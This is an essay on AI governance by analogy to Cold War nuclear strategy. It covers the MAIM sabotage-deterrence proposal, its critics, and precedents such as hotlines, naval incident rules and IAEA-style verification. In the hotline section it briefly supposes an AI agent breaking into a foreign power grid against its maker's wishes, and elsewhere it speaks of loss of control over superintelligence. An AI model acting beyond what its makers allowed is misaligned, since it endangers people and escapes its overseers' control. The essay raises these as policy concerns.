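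Defenders reply that the evidence persuaded people. Donors did not invent the absence of war between the superpowers. When the Soviet and East European archives began to open after 1991, scholars could check Western accounts against the other side's documents, and many of those accounts held up. Defenders can cite Judt himself, who praised an earlier Gaddis book in The New York Review of Books nine years before he attacked Gaddis as a triumphalist. In that review he wrote that "revisionism", the search for proof that the United States bore the main responsibility for the Cold War, was "now a dead duck".

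Dissenters have also been heard. The historian Paul Thomas Chamberlin wrote *The Cold War's Killing Fields: Rethinking the Long Peace* (2018) as an answer to Gaddis. Hudson, a US Army colonel, reviewed it in the American military's own journal (*The Cold War and The Cold War's Killing Fields*, 2019). He thought the book was at times unfair to American policymakers, but judged that its virtues strongly outweighed its flaws. A community that was simply protecting a myth would probably have ignored the book.

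The reply is strongest on the fact that the United States and the Soviet Union never fought a full-scale war, which hardly anyone disputes. The archives have also supported the traditional account of how the Cold War began and of what Soviet rule meant in Eastern Europe. The reply is weaker on whether Western leaders handled the danger well. Even if Stalin was mostly to blame, it does not follow that they did, and new documents have often made their handling look worse. The missile trade, for example, came to light because Soviet witnesses and declassified files contradicted the American officials who had managed the crisis.

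## The proposal to deter AI rivals with the threat of sabotage

The most literal proposal for governing AI like nuclear weapons came from Hendrycks and Schmidt (2025), in *A Cold War Model for AI*, an article for *Time* magazine. Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, and Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google. They accepted the favourable view of the Cold War. Under mutual assured destruction (MAD), each side can destroy the other even after suffering a first strike, and they wrote that this had "prevented catastrophic conflict for decades" despite its flaws. They expected a similar standoff over AI, in which a country that tried to gain a decisive lead would face sabotage by its rivals.

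They set out the idea at greater length in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), written with Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, and called it mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). Deterrence is one of three parts of their strategy. The online version of the TIME article, *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, describes the other two. One is for the United States to keep advanced AI chips away from dangerous people, tracking them somewhat as governments track uranium. The other is to make more chips at home, because the country relies heavily on Taiwan for them.

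MAIM is both a forecast and a recommendation. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think states will threaten each other's AI projects whether or not anybody plans it. They want governments to organise these threats to restrain an AI race without starting a war.

### From fear to sabotage

The argument starts with what a country could do with superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, say the most plausible route to it is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without human help. A lead of a few months could then grow until nobody could catch up, and the leader could develop new weapons faster than anyone could counter them. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, report the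 worry that such an AI might take away a rival's second-strike capability by finding its submarines and mobile missile launchers, or by designing an impenetrable missile defence.

The leading country might also lose control of its AI, which would endanger everyone. Its rivals therefore have reason to be afraid whether the project goes well or badly, and promises wouldn't reassure them much. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that Russia would not be comforted if the United States said its superintelligence was for peaceful use. *Superintelligence Strategy* concludes that "superpowers will not accept a large disadvantage in AI capabilities."

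Some scholars doubt that the disadvantage would be so dangerous. An article from LawAI argues that nuclear deterrence is still the most important element of the race. If submarines can still hide, a country that loses the AI race can destroy the winner, so it has less reason to fear conquest. In a paper for Perry World House and RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), the political scientist James Fearon thinks that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even against a superintelligence. This weakens the argument about conquest but not the one about loss of control, because nuclear weapons are little use against an AI that nobody commands. Rendall and colleagues add that fear of a disarming strike could make governments quick to attack even if the fear were unjustified.

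A frightened government would next have to find out what its rival was doing. Hendrycks and Khoja think this is fairly easy at present because intelligence agencies routinely spy on rivals' technology, most AI companies have poor security, and the largest data centres are too big and too hot to hide underground.

If espionage revealed a dangerous project, the government could escalate its response in steps. It could secretly interfere with the training of AI models, then launch cyberattacks openly, then strike data centres or their power supply, and finally attack targets unrelated to AI. Starting with the mildest measures gives the other country a chance to back down and shows whether those measures are enough.

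Hendrycks and his co-authors recommend several measures to keep this standoff stable:

- Governments should explain in advance what kinds of AI research they would attack, and how their response would escalate.
- Data centres should be far from cities, so that a strike on one would kill fewer people.
- Neither side should protect its AI projects so heavily that the other sees it as preparation for a bid for dominance.
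- Both should accept some inspection, eventually with the help of AI, so that nobody attacks a data centre that merely runs consumer services.

### How far this is from MAD

MAD deters each side from using weapons that both already have, whereas MAIM would deter a country from building something that nobody has yet. Under MAD, a government retaliates only after an enemy attacks, while under MAIM it acts first, in peacetime, because of what a rival may soon be able to do. Such an act is much closer to a preventive attack than to anything in the theory of second-strike forces.

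Hendrycks and Khoja accept much of this. They describe MAIM as preemption, compare it with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme, and say they mention MAD mainly to help explain the idea. They therefore reject the objections that MAIM lacks a reliable means of retaliation and that a victim of sabotage might not know whom to blame. A government that expects its project to fail has little reason to start it, whoever would be responsible. Strategists call this deterrence by denial, whereas MAD is deterrence by punishment, which threatens retaliation so severe that even a successful attack would not be worthwhile.

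Denial has precedents. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's atomic programme, American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's, and American cyber sabotage of North Korea's. But Germany and Iran had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, and North Korea built its arsenal anyway. The Kennedy and Johnson administrations considered attacking China's nuclear programme before its first test in 1964, but decided against it. In none of these cases did one nuclear superpower sabotage another's most valuable technology.

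Another difference is that nuclear strategists approved of hidden submarines, whereas MAIM works only while AI projects remain visible and easy to damage. The RAND political scientist Michael Mazarr argues that this "inverts the true logic of Cold War MAD" (Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*).

A defender of MAIM could argue that MAD also needed vulnerable targets, namely cities, and that data centres now serve the same purpose. The comparison is only partly reassuring, because a country that wrecks a rival's AI project while protecting its own moves ahead in the race. It may therefore be tempted to attack even if the project is not especially dangerous. Neither superpower had much to gain by destroying the other's cities, since doing so would not have helped it survive the retaliation.

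### When the threat works

A simple example with made-up numbers shows what the threat has to achieve. A government can race for superintelligence or hold back. Winning the race is worth 100 to it, but if its rival detects the attempt and successfully sabotages it, the government loses 10. Holding back is worth 50, since both countries then go on developing weaker AI in reasonable safety. The example ignores the possibility of war.

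Suppose that the rival has a 60% chance of detecting the project and that sabotage then succeeds 70% of the time. The project fails in 42% of cases, and racing is worth

0.58 × 100 − 0.42 × 10 = 53.8

That is slightly more than 50, so the government races. If the chance of detection rises to 90%, the project fails in 63% of cases, and racing is worth

0.37 × 100 − 0.63 × 10 = 30.7

Now the government does better by holding back. If sabotage succeeds 70% of the time, the threat starts to work once the chance of detection passes about 65%. Supporters of MAIM care so much about transparency because better inspection can stop the race even if nobody gets better at sabotage.

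The result depends just as much on the other numbers. The table starts from the second case, with 90% detection, and changes one thing at a time.

| Change | Value of racing | Value of holding back |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.7 | 50 |
| Better protection cuts the success of sabotage to 40% | 60.4 | 50 |
| Sabotage only delays the project, which still wins half the time | 62.2 | 50 |
| Winning is worth 200 | 67.7 | 50 |
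| Holding back is worth 10 | 30.7 | 10 |

Any one of these four changes makes racing the better choice again, and critics of MAIM have given reasons to expect all of them. Most of their other objections concern detection.

### Seeing what a rival is doing

In 1949 American and British weather aircraft detected the first Soviet nuclear test by collecting radioactive particles on paper filters. Even then, some senior officials in Washington did not believe the test had happened. The Modern War Institute at West Point, which recounts this, doubts that any equivalent method will detect the first superintelligence when someone builds it.

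Jason Ross Arnold develops the objection in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). Chips, computing power and data centres are the easiest things to watch, but they may be poor guides to progress. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that had cost much less than its American competitors, partly because of better algorithms. Its release surprised senior officials of both the Biden and Trump administrations. Arnold also expects progress to come in sudden bursts, at many laboratories at once. Spies who check a rival's progress can also steal its results, so the monitoring itself could increase tension.

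American agencies might miss an important new design, or see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud computing service and conclude that it was about to build a superintelligence. False alarms could easily outnumber correct ones. Suppose that 10 out of every 100 large AI projects are dangerous, and that an agency detects nine of those but also wrongly flags a fifth of the harmless projects. It would raise 27 alarms, and 18 of them would be false.

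False alarms also weaken deterrence, because a country that holds back may suffer sabotage anyway. In the example above, if a harmless programme has a 20% chance of causing a false alarm, the value of holding back falls from 50 to 41.6. Racing is worth 46.1 if the rival has a 70% chance of detecting it, so a government that would hold back if there were no false alarms will race when they are this common.

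Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor visibility would make any race to superintelligence dangerous, even without MAIM. They also think the threat of sabotage would help solve the problem, because it gives governments a way to demand inspections. In *Refining MAIM*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of advanced AI, David Abecassis argues that this is circular. A government can't credibly threaten to punish something it can't see, so it needs the inspections before it can make the threat that is supposed to produce them.

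Governments may not need inspections before they can threaten sabotage. They already learn a good deal through ordinary espionage, and a crude threat based on crude information might be enough to secure a first round of inspections. This is easier to imagine for data centres, which are large and stay where they are, than for a new algorithm.

### Where the red line is

Even a government with excellent information would have to decide when to act. Hendrycks has suggested a red line at fully automated AI research by thousands of AI systems. He and Khoja expect such research to take months or years to produce a superintelligence, which would leave time to disrupt it.

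Abecassis thinks this is about as late as anyone could wait. If the recursion goes faster than expected, the response will come too late. It is also hard to tell when the line has been crossed, because AI will take over research gradually and perhaps no single step will look like a provocation. Rendall and colleagues write that AI coding agents already play a crucial role in AI engineering, and suggest that the early stages of a self-reinforcing process may have begun. Moving the line back to the development of models that *could* automate research creates another difficulty, because work on one AI ability can improve others. A company that sets out to build a better programming assistant may also build a better AI researcher.

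Hendrycks and Khoja reply that deterrence does not need an exact line. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. Nobody knows exactly how destructive it would have to be, but nobody has taken down the American power grid. Rivals could also clarify their positions by talking. If that failed, the first small acts of sabotage would show that one of them had gone too far.

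The power grid is a convenient example, however, because everyone would notice if it went down, and the only uncertainty is about the response. With AI research, rivals may not know whether the forbidden act has happened at all. Secret sabotage is also a poor warning, because AI training runs can fail for innocent reasons, and engineers who mistake sabotage for a software fault will not learn that they have crossed a line. Hendrycks and Khoja are right that a threat can deter without anyone knowing who would carry it out, but escalating warnings work only if the target can tell who sent them.

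Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in data centres. Such limits would be easier to monitor and enforce. They would also delay some of the benefits of AI, which Hendrycks and his co-authors had hoped to preserve while deterring only the dangerous projects. Hendrycks and Khoja leave room for earlier red lines if recursion turns out to be too late.

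### Whether sabotage would stop a project

Abecassis thinks the third line of the table, in which sabotage causes only a delay, is the most likely case. Developers save copies of their models during training and can go back to an earlier copy if something goes wrong. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. In exercises Abecassis has watched, the United States and China sabotaged each other's AI programmes, but so far this has only slowed AI development, not halted it. He acknowledges that a few exercises are weak evidence about real governments, but the result fits the history of Iran's and North Korea's nuclear programmes.

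If sabotage only slows a project down, a government that wants to deter the project has to threaten something worse. In the example, at 60% detection, doubling the loss from sabotage from 10 to 20 lowers the value of racing to 49.6, just below the value of holding back. But inflicting a larger loss means attacking things other than the AI project. This changes the threat from denial to punishment and makes a wider war more likely.

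Mazarr and two RAND colleagues, Iskander Rehman and Karl Mueller, had already made a broader version of this objection. They argued that neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. They also pointed out that a country which stops its own AI programme to avoid an attack loses about as much as it would if the attack succeeded, so it may as well carry on. I think this last point, which is also the last line of the table, is the most damaging for MAIM, because the threat only works if a country that holds back keeps something worth having.

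Hendrycks and Khoja answer first that AI development is more fragile than it looks, because it depends on billions of dollars' worth of hardware and on supply chains that a powerful state could block for months or years. Their second answer is that MAIM can be useful even if it stops no one. A country that expects sabotage has to spend money on protection, which leaves less for research, and it may choose safer methods if the threats apply mainly to the riskiest ones. These are reasonable points, but they support the claim that threats can slow a race, which is more modest than the original claim that threats can deter it.

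AI projects may not remain easy to sabotage, either. In *Against racing to AGI* (2025), Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum agree that MAIM could slow both sides down. But if AI projects became very resistant to covert sabotage and cyberattack, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, which they consider dangerously unstable.

### When the winner takes everything

In January 2026 the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, published *The Nuclear Fallacy*, which argues that deterrence cannot stop a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches humans at most intellectual work. The first country to build AGI might gain permanent supremacy, and the second might lose its sovereignty. So both governments could know that the technology was unsafe and still rush to deploy it, because each feared the other getting it first even more. The essay calls this the "suicide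 region".

The finance scholar David Tan gives a mathematical version of the argument in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025). He shows that if a catastrophe would hit both sides equally, a government will not necessarily slow down as the possible catastrophe gets worse.

A much simpler calculation than Tan's conveys the idea. Suppose that somebody is certain to deploy a superintelligence, and that it has a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe that costs each country an amount D, whoever builds it. Otherwise the winner gets 100 and the loser gets nothing. The expected values are

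first: 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × D

second: 0.5 × 0 − 0.5 × D

Being first is better by 50 however large D is, because D, the harm from the catastrophe, appears in both lines and cancels out. It does not cancel under MAD, where a government that refrains from attacking can usually expect to avoid the catastrophe. Waiting offers no such protection in Tan's race. Tan concludes that even a serious AI accident would not end the race if the prize stayed the same.

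The case for deterrence by sabotage depends heavily on the assumption that the race has already begun. According to Tan, RAND's *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* models an earlier stage, when both countries can still choose whether to race. It finds that mutual restraint can be stable if the expected harm from an AI that doesn't act as its makers intended is greater than the advantage of being first. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) likewise argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

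Hendrycks and Khoja wrote before the Lowy essay appeared, but their argument contains a reply to it. Besides racing or waiting, a government can try to stop its rival. If sabotage works, it removes the danger, D, as well as the rival's prize, so D no longer cancels out. The winner-takes-all objection is therefore strongest where sabotage is least effective. The reply also has the unpleasant implication that the more a government fears the catastrophe, the better its reasons for attacking.

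Tan would instead change the payoffs by making developers liable for unsafe deployment and by sharing the winner's gains. Tan recognises that liability would have to deter developers in advance, because nobody could collect damages after an extinction. Sharing the gains addresses RAND's complaint that a country that holds back loses its AI programme. In the last line of the table, raising the value of holding back from 10 to 40 would be enough to make the threat of sabotage work again.

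### The risk of nuclear war

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr feared that MAIM would produce a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Each government would watch the other's research with near paranoia, and would have promised to attack on evidence that is bound to be ambiguous. A country close to superintelligence would also have a reason to hurry, since success might allow it to block the attack.

Arnold describes how this could turn into a spiral much like the one between Schelling's householder and burglar, except that both sides would be nervous about research as well as weapons.

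It is uncertain how likely a government would be to start a preventive war over AI. Burdette and Demelash's *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* sets out a framework of the conditions that make such a war over AGI more or less likely. Rendall and colleagues, who draw on that work, find it hard to imagine the United States or China going to war with a nuclear power over "ostensibly harmless activity". Policymakers may well dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it is too late to attack. But the United States risked nuclear war over the missiles in Cuba, and Rendall and colleagues think a government might take that risk again if it could see a rival's AI improving itself rapidly. Taiwan adds to the danger because it produces a large share of the world's advanced chips and is already a possible cause of war.

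Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the danger comes from superintelligence, not from MAIM. They argue that a bid for total dominance is itself aggressive, that rivals will respond to it with or without a doctrine, and that agreed warnings and inspections are better than improvised attacks. They accept that a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals or stealing their models.

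This defence is strong if governments are going to threaten each other's data centres anyway. Otherwise, announcing such threats could create the danger the doctrine is supposed to manage. How governments have behaved since 2025 therefore matters a good deal.

### What governments have done so far

Neither the United States nor China has publicly adopted MAIM. Mazarr wrote in 2026 that neither seemed to be thinking in those terms. American officials assumed that the United States was ahead and could stay ahead. Most reports suggested that Chinese experts saw the competition as gradual, thought that putting AI to use mattered as much as having the best model, and did not expect a sudden strategic defeat.

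American rhetoric is more consistent with racing than with mutual restraint. In 2024 a congressional commission on China recommended a programme to acquire AGI, modelled on the Manhattan Project, and Rendall and colleagues quote President Trump's slogan, "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" Rendall and colleagues judged in October 2026 that China did not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence, but there are signs of growing alarm in Beijing. In *We're all going to die?*, Gunitsky (2026) reports that China's state security minister wrote in September that American AI posed serious risks to Chinese infrastructure.

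This counts against the forecast that MAIM would become the default, but not decisively, because successful covert sabotage would probably stay secret for years. Governments may also behave differently once they believe a rival is close to superintelligence, which is the situation Hendrycks and his co-authors had in mind.

Researchers at RAND have proposed nearly the opposite policy. Mazarr wants the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, and to disperse and protect their own so that an attack would achieve little. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, also recommend making the AI industry more resilient. They too draw on the Cold War, specifically the developments that stabilised the nuclear rivalry, and they aim neither to win the AI race nor to slow it down.

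Both camps can cite a Cold War precedent, because mutual assured destruction left cities exposed while protecting missiles. Protecting AI projects makes an attack less tempting, but it also removes the threat meant to discourage racing. Mazarr can accept losing that threat because he expects superintelligence to arrive unevenly and in many small steps, with no country gaining a decisive lead. He concedes that governments might think differently if a single, profound threshold appeared. Hendrycks and Khoja believe that recursion is such a threshold and that several leading AI companies plan to cross it.

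## The proposal to copy Cold War arms control and crisis management

From 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union added hotlines, rules, treaties and inspections to their threats, and many people would rather copy those measures than the threats when governing AI. Unlike the sabotage that MAIM relies on, arms control needs the rival's agreement, so its supporters have to show that both sides would want it.

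### The case for talking early

Henry Kissinger negotiated the first limits on American and Soviet missiles as President Nixon's national security adviser. Half a century later, weeks before his death, he and Graham Allison applied that experience to AI in *The Path to AI Arms Control* (2023). They argue that the United States and the Soviet Union "discovered islands of shared interests" even as they raced to build weapons that could kill hundreds of millions of people. Both wanted to avoid an accidental war. Both also wanted to keep the bomb from other countries and terrorists, so each had a reason to explain to the other how it guarded its own weapons.

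Kissinger and Allison think the United States and China are in a similar position to the Cold War superpowers, because only these two can train the most advanced AI models. That gives them "a narrow window of opportunity" to agree on limits before others catch up. They wanted President Biden and the Chinese leader, Xi Jinping, to begin by privately discussing the dangers each saw. A joint group of scientists would advise them. Formal negotiations would follow, and eventually an international agency comparable to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear programmes.

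The essay cautions that "history is not a cookbook" and names three differences between AI and nuclear weapons. Private companies lead AI development. AI is digital, so rivals can't count it as they counted missiles. It is also advancing too fast for long negotiations.

The essay also dismisses proposals to pause AI, abolish it or put it under a global governing body, on the grounds that no great power has ever given up a technology that a rival might use to threaten its survival. This doesn't necessarily rule out an AI version of the IAEA, because the IAEA inspects facilities that governments continue to own. The American plan of 1946, which the Soviet Union refused, would have made an international authority the only owner of atomic weapons.

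The third difference is harder to overcome. The talks that produced the 1972 missile limits took two and a half years, and the superpowers had already been building missiles for more than a decade.

Niall Ferguson (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, thinks the United States and China are in a second Cold War and should go straight to détente, without first going through a crisis like the one over Cuban missiles. The Soviets would not discuss limits until their forces had caught up with the American ones, but Ferguson argues that China should want limits now, "precisely because it is behind."

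Ferguson's main example is Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic that proved extremely good at finding flaws in software, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in an operating system known for its security. China had nothing comparable. Ferguson likens the situation to the American atomic monopoly of 1945 to 1949, and thinks Xi might reasonably fear a crippling cyberattack. Xi might then act first, most obviously by taking control of Taiwan's chip industry. China could do this without invading, by announcing that it would collect customs duties on the island's imports and leaving Washington to decide whether to fight.

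Ferguson thinks the United States should want an agreement too, because it now spends more on interest than on defence and used up a worrying share of its munitions in the 2026 war with Iran.

The atomic monopoly is an awkward precedent for Ferguson. The Soviet Union was behind and vulnerable in 1946, yet it rejected international control and went on to build a bomb. A country that is behind may see a limit as a way of keeping it behind. Ferguson answers that President Truman's government was unusually restrained, so Stalin had less to fear than Xi does. That may be right, but a more frightened China would also have less reason to trust an American offer.

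The leading country's reasons to agree are even less clear. Daley (2026) notes in *Proving the Negative* that if a lead in AI proves lasting and decisive, the country behind may welcome monitoring, but the leader has no incentive to take part. Ferguson himself quotes Anthropic's advice that American policy should "lock in a 12-24 month lead." His argument works best if American leaders believe their advantage is temporary.

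### The hotline

During the Cuban missile crisis in October 1962, Khrushchev's first long message offering a settlement took roughly half a day to reach Kennedy in translation. The Soviet ambassador in Washington later recalled handing his coded telegrams to a Western Union messenger on a bicycle. By the end of the crisis, Khrushchev was so worried about delay that he had his acceptance read out on Radio Moscow.

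The hotline of 1963 fixed this problem. It was a pair of teleprinter circuits, not a red telephone, because written messages give translators time to work and leaders time to think. Its first serious test came in June 1967, during the war between Israel and its Arab neighbours. Israeli forces attacked the *Liberty*, an American intelligence ship, and American carrier aircraft took off towards it. The Soviet navy was nearby and could have thought the United States was entering the war. President Johnson used the hotline to tell Moscow where the planes were going and why.

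Setting up a hotline doesn't guarantee that the other side will answer. The United States and China have had hotlines between their leaders since 1998 and between their defence ministries since 2008. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, the US defence secretary asked to speak to his Chinese counterpart, who declined. American officials see these hotlines as a way to manage a crisis, but Chinese officials have tended to withhold contact when they are angry.

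In September 2026 the US and Chinese governments agreed to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), a news report, called "nuclear-hotline-style." The channel could be useful if, for example, an AI agent belonging to an American company broke into the computers of a Chinese electricity grid against its maker's wishes. Chinese officials would probably suspect an attack by the US government, and a quick message might persuade them otherwise.

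But Johnson knew where his aircraft were going, whereas an American president might learn about the AI agent from the Chinese and then have to ask a private company what had happened. *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age* (Shaw, Herzog and Potter, 2026) observes that AI laboratories can change global security faster than governments can design rules for them. A channel between two governments will therefore work much better if each government requires its own companies to report incidents quickly.

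### Rules for close encounters

During the 1960s, American and Soviet warships followed and dangerously harassed each other at sea. Ships cut across each other's bows, aircraft flew low over decks, and gunners aimed at ships they had no orders to attack. In May 1967 the American destroyer *Walker* collided with Soviet warships on two consecutive days.

The Incidents at Sea Agreement of 1972 required American and Soviet naval ships to keep clear of each other and signal their intentions. Crews could not simulate attacks by pointing guns or missile launchers at the other side. Each navy warned of dangerous exercises in advance and complained about violations directly to the other, through naval attachés. Officers from the two navies met every year to go over what had gone wrong.

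The agreement put no limits on ships, but American navy officials said it made confrontations rarer. Its annual meetings continued after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, when much else in the relationship broke down. The agreement was less useful when a government wanted a confrontation. In 1988 Soviet ships deliberately bumped two American warships in the Black Sea, in a dispute about whether the American ships had a right to be there.

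In 2021 the political scientist Michael Horowitz and the defence analyst Paul Scharre suggested a similar agreement for autonomous ships, aircraft and vehicles. It could require them to carry markings, keep a certain distance from foreign forces, and signal before changing course. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (Lamberth and Scharre 2023) examines what makes military AI difficult to control and which early steps might help.

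The 1972 agreement is one of the most promising precedents because it needed no inspectors. If a destroyer came too close, the crew of the other ship saw it and could take photographs. A crew could do the same with a drone boat, and software might even follow the rules more reliably than a human captain. It would be difficult to find out why a drone came too close, because an order from its commander, a software fault or interference by a third country could each be the cause. The method also does not extend to cyberspace, where the victim often can't see who is there.

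### Limits on weapons

The 1972 missile agreement limited launchers because satellites could count them. Each side promised not to interfere with the other's satellites or hide its launchers from them. This made the limits easy to check, but the agreement did not limit the warheads inside the missiles, which satellites could not see. Both countries went on fitting several warheads to each missile, with the effects on stability described earlier. Kissinger said in 1974 that he wished he had thought harder about a world of multiple warheads before it arrived.

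Negotiators partly solved the problem with a counting rule. Under the second agreement, signed in 1979, if a country had ever tested a type of missile with ten warheads, every missile of that type counted as carrying ten. The rule was crude and sometimes wrong, but it could be applied without inspecting the inside of each missile.

Under the INF Treaty of 1987, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles, and each let the other's inspectors live beside one of its factories. *If you can't trust then verify*, an essay on the internet forum LessWrong, describes how Americans outside a Russian missile plant X-rayed any container big enough to hold a banned missile, while Russians did the equivalent in Utah. The Americans stayed for about two decades, including an extension under a later treaty.

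*Trust but Quantify* (Wan, Miars and colleagues, 2026) says that an arms control agreement is only as strong as its ability to verify compliance. The 1972 Biological Weapons Convention supports this claim. It banned a whole class of weapons without any inspections, and the Soviet Union signed it and then secretly ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. This is a worrying precedent for AI because AI laboratories, like biological ones, look alike whether their purpose is peaceful or not.

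The AI counterpart of a launcher limit would be a limit on something physical, most likely computer chips or the computation used to train a model. The experience of 1972 suggests that companies and governments would then compete harder on whatever the treaty did not limit, such as algorithms.

### The inspectorate

Kennedy feared in 1963 that fifteen to twenty-five countries might have nuclear weapons within about a decade. Nine have them today. Countries that agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons under the Non-Proliferation Treaty got help with civilian nuclear technology and a promise of disarmament talks. The IAEA, which predates the treaty, checks that they comply.

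The International Atomic Energy Agency checks nuclear material largely by accounting. A country declares its material, and inspectors compare the records with what they find, using seals and cameras to monitor it between visits. They aim to detect in time if anyone removes a "significant quantity", roughly what a first bomb would require. The agency sets this at 8 kilograms for plutonium.

The system has had serious failures. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had been running a secret bomb programme, partly at sites next to the ones they had been inspecting. In 1992 they caught North Korea giving a false account of its plutonium, but it still left the treaty and, in 2006, tested a bomb. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined. The treaty deserves only part of the credit for the low number of countries with nuclear weapons, since the United States had promised to protect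 countries such as West Germany and Japan.

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, cited the IAEA as a precedent before the US Senate in May 2023. The historian Elisabeth Röhrlich, who has written a history of the agency, thinks its founding gives little reason to expect quick solutions. In *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory*, she rejects the simple story that Hiroshima shocked world leaders into stopping the spread of the bomb. Several of the people involved did not believe anyone could stop it, and more than a decade passed between the end of the Second World War and the agency's creation in 1957.

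President Eisenhower proposed the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) in 1953 to spread civilian nuclear technology while limiting military use. According to Röhrlich, he also wanted to make nuclear development respectable, draw attention away from weapons and put the United States in charge of the new order. An AI company or government that calls for an AI version of the IAEA may likewise hope to lead the field that the agency would regulate.

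Röhrlich also disputes a standard objection to the comparison, that nuclear technology has a clear line between peaceful and dangerous uses while AI has none. Most crises over the spread of nuclear weapons were arguments about where the line lay. Governments drew it through years of negotiation and adopted the safeguards they could agree on, which were not always the most reliable. That AI has no obvious line today does not prove that nobody can draw one, though it does suggest that drawing one will be slow.

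Ferguson proposes that the United States and China use their joint dominance to create a non-proliferation regime for models as capable as Mythos. Horowitz and the researcher Lauren Kahn reject this approach because AI is a general-purpose technology. Negotiators would also have little time. Ferguson reports Anthropic's estimate that others would match Mythos within six to eighteen months, which is less time than the 1972 missile talks took. In addition, the inventory checks that reveal stolen plutonium would not detect a copied model, because the original is still there.

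### Three inspections or seven

All of these treaty models depend on verification. In early 1963 the superpowers were close to banning all nuclear tests. As Daley recounts, Khrushchev had proposed three inspections a year on each side's territory, and Washington was asking for seven. Inspections mattered because seismographs could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake. The two sides never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed later that year did not ban underground tests.

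An example with made-up numbers shows what they were arguing about. Suppose seismographs pick up 70 doubtful tremors in a year, and five of them are secret tests. Inspectors visit the sites of randomly chosen tremors and always recognise a test. The first row of the table gives their chance of catching at least one test. The second row gives the same chance after better seismographs have ruled out 50 of the earthquakes, leaving 20 doubtful tremors.

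| Doubtful tremors, including five tests | Three inspections | Seven inspections |
|---|---|---|
| 70 | 20% | 42% |
| 20 | 60% | 92% |

Better seismographs are more useful than increasing the number of inspections from three to seven, even though seven inspections are about twice as good as three. Better seismographs also don't require the Soviet Union to admit any more foreign inspectors.

A government cannot calculate which of these percentages is enough. A 20% chance of exposure might deter a country that cared about its reputation, while an American senator who distrusted the Soviets might reject 92%. Three and seven were both political judgements about how much doubt a government could accept and how much spying it would tolerate in return. Daley stresses that neither number came from a technical expert.

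People working on AI disagree about whether technical or political obstacles matter more. The Center for Humane Technology, an American non-profit, says nuclear agreements became possible largely because engineers built the tools to check compliance. In *Trust, but P(verify)* (2026), Panda and McKeon, who both come from nuclear policy, accept that technology set limits but think the main obstacles were political.

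The later history of the test ban favours Panda and McKeon, since good sensors were necessary for the treaty but far from sufficient. Negotiators finally completed a treaty against all nuclear tests in 1996, and its worldwide network of sensors has detected every test North Korea has announced. Yet the treaty has never entered into force. The United States did not ratify it, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. *Nuclear arms control policies and safety in artificial intelligence*, from the Finnish Institute of International Affairs, lists Russia's withdrawal among several recent setbacks.

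### What an inspector would learn

Daley tests these lessons on a hypothetical agreement between the United States and China. Each country would have to declare in advance any training run (the process that produces an AI model) that would use more than a set amount of computation. Laboratories, cloud companies and owners of large computing clusters would keep records that nobody could alter without detection. A joint secretariat would compare these records with lists of chips and could ask to visit if it found a discrepancy. The two governments would agree beforehand on what counted as a serious breach and what the consequences would be.

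The agreement would not stop anyone from building anything. Each side would simply get warning of what the other was doing.

The first problem is that inspectors can also spy, as Charles Ferguson warned. Daley cites the political scientists Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman, who used the same point to explain why arms control is so rare. For example, a log proving that a company stayed below the limit might also reveal how efficiently it trains its models.

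Cryptography may help with verification. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, describes techniques that let one party run an agreed program on its private data and prove to another that the result is genuine, without showing the data. An American company could use them to prove that a training run stayed below the computation limit without revealing its methods. This would be much better than letting foreign inspectors into its buildings, but it would not reveal chips that the company had failed to declare.

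Daley worries most that solving one of these problems can make another worse. If governments reveal less, more doubt remains, and domestic opponents of the agreement will use it to demand more inspections. If analysts get better tools, they will catch more violations but also extract more secrets from the same records. The test ban was easier in this respect because better seismographs exposed explosions and revealed little else.

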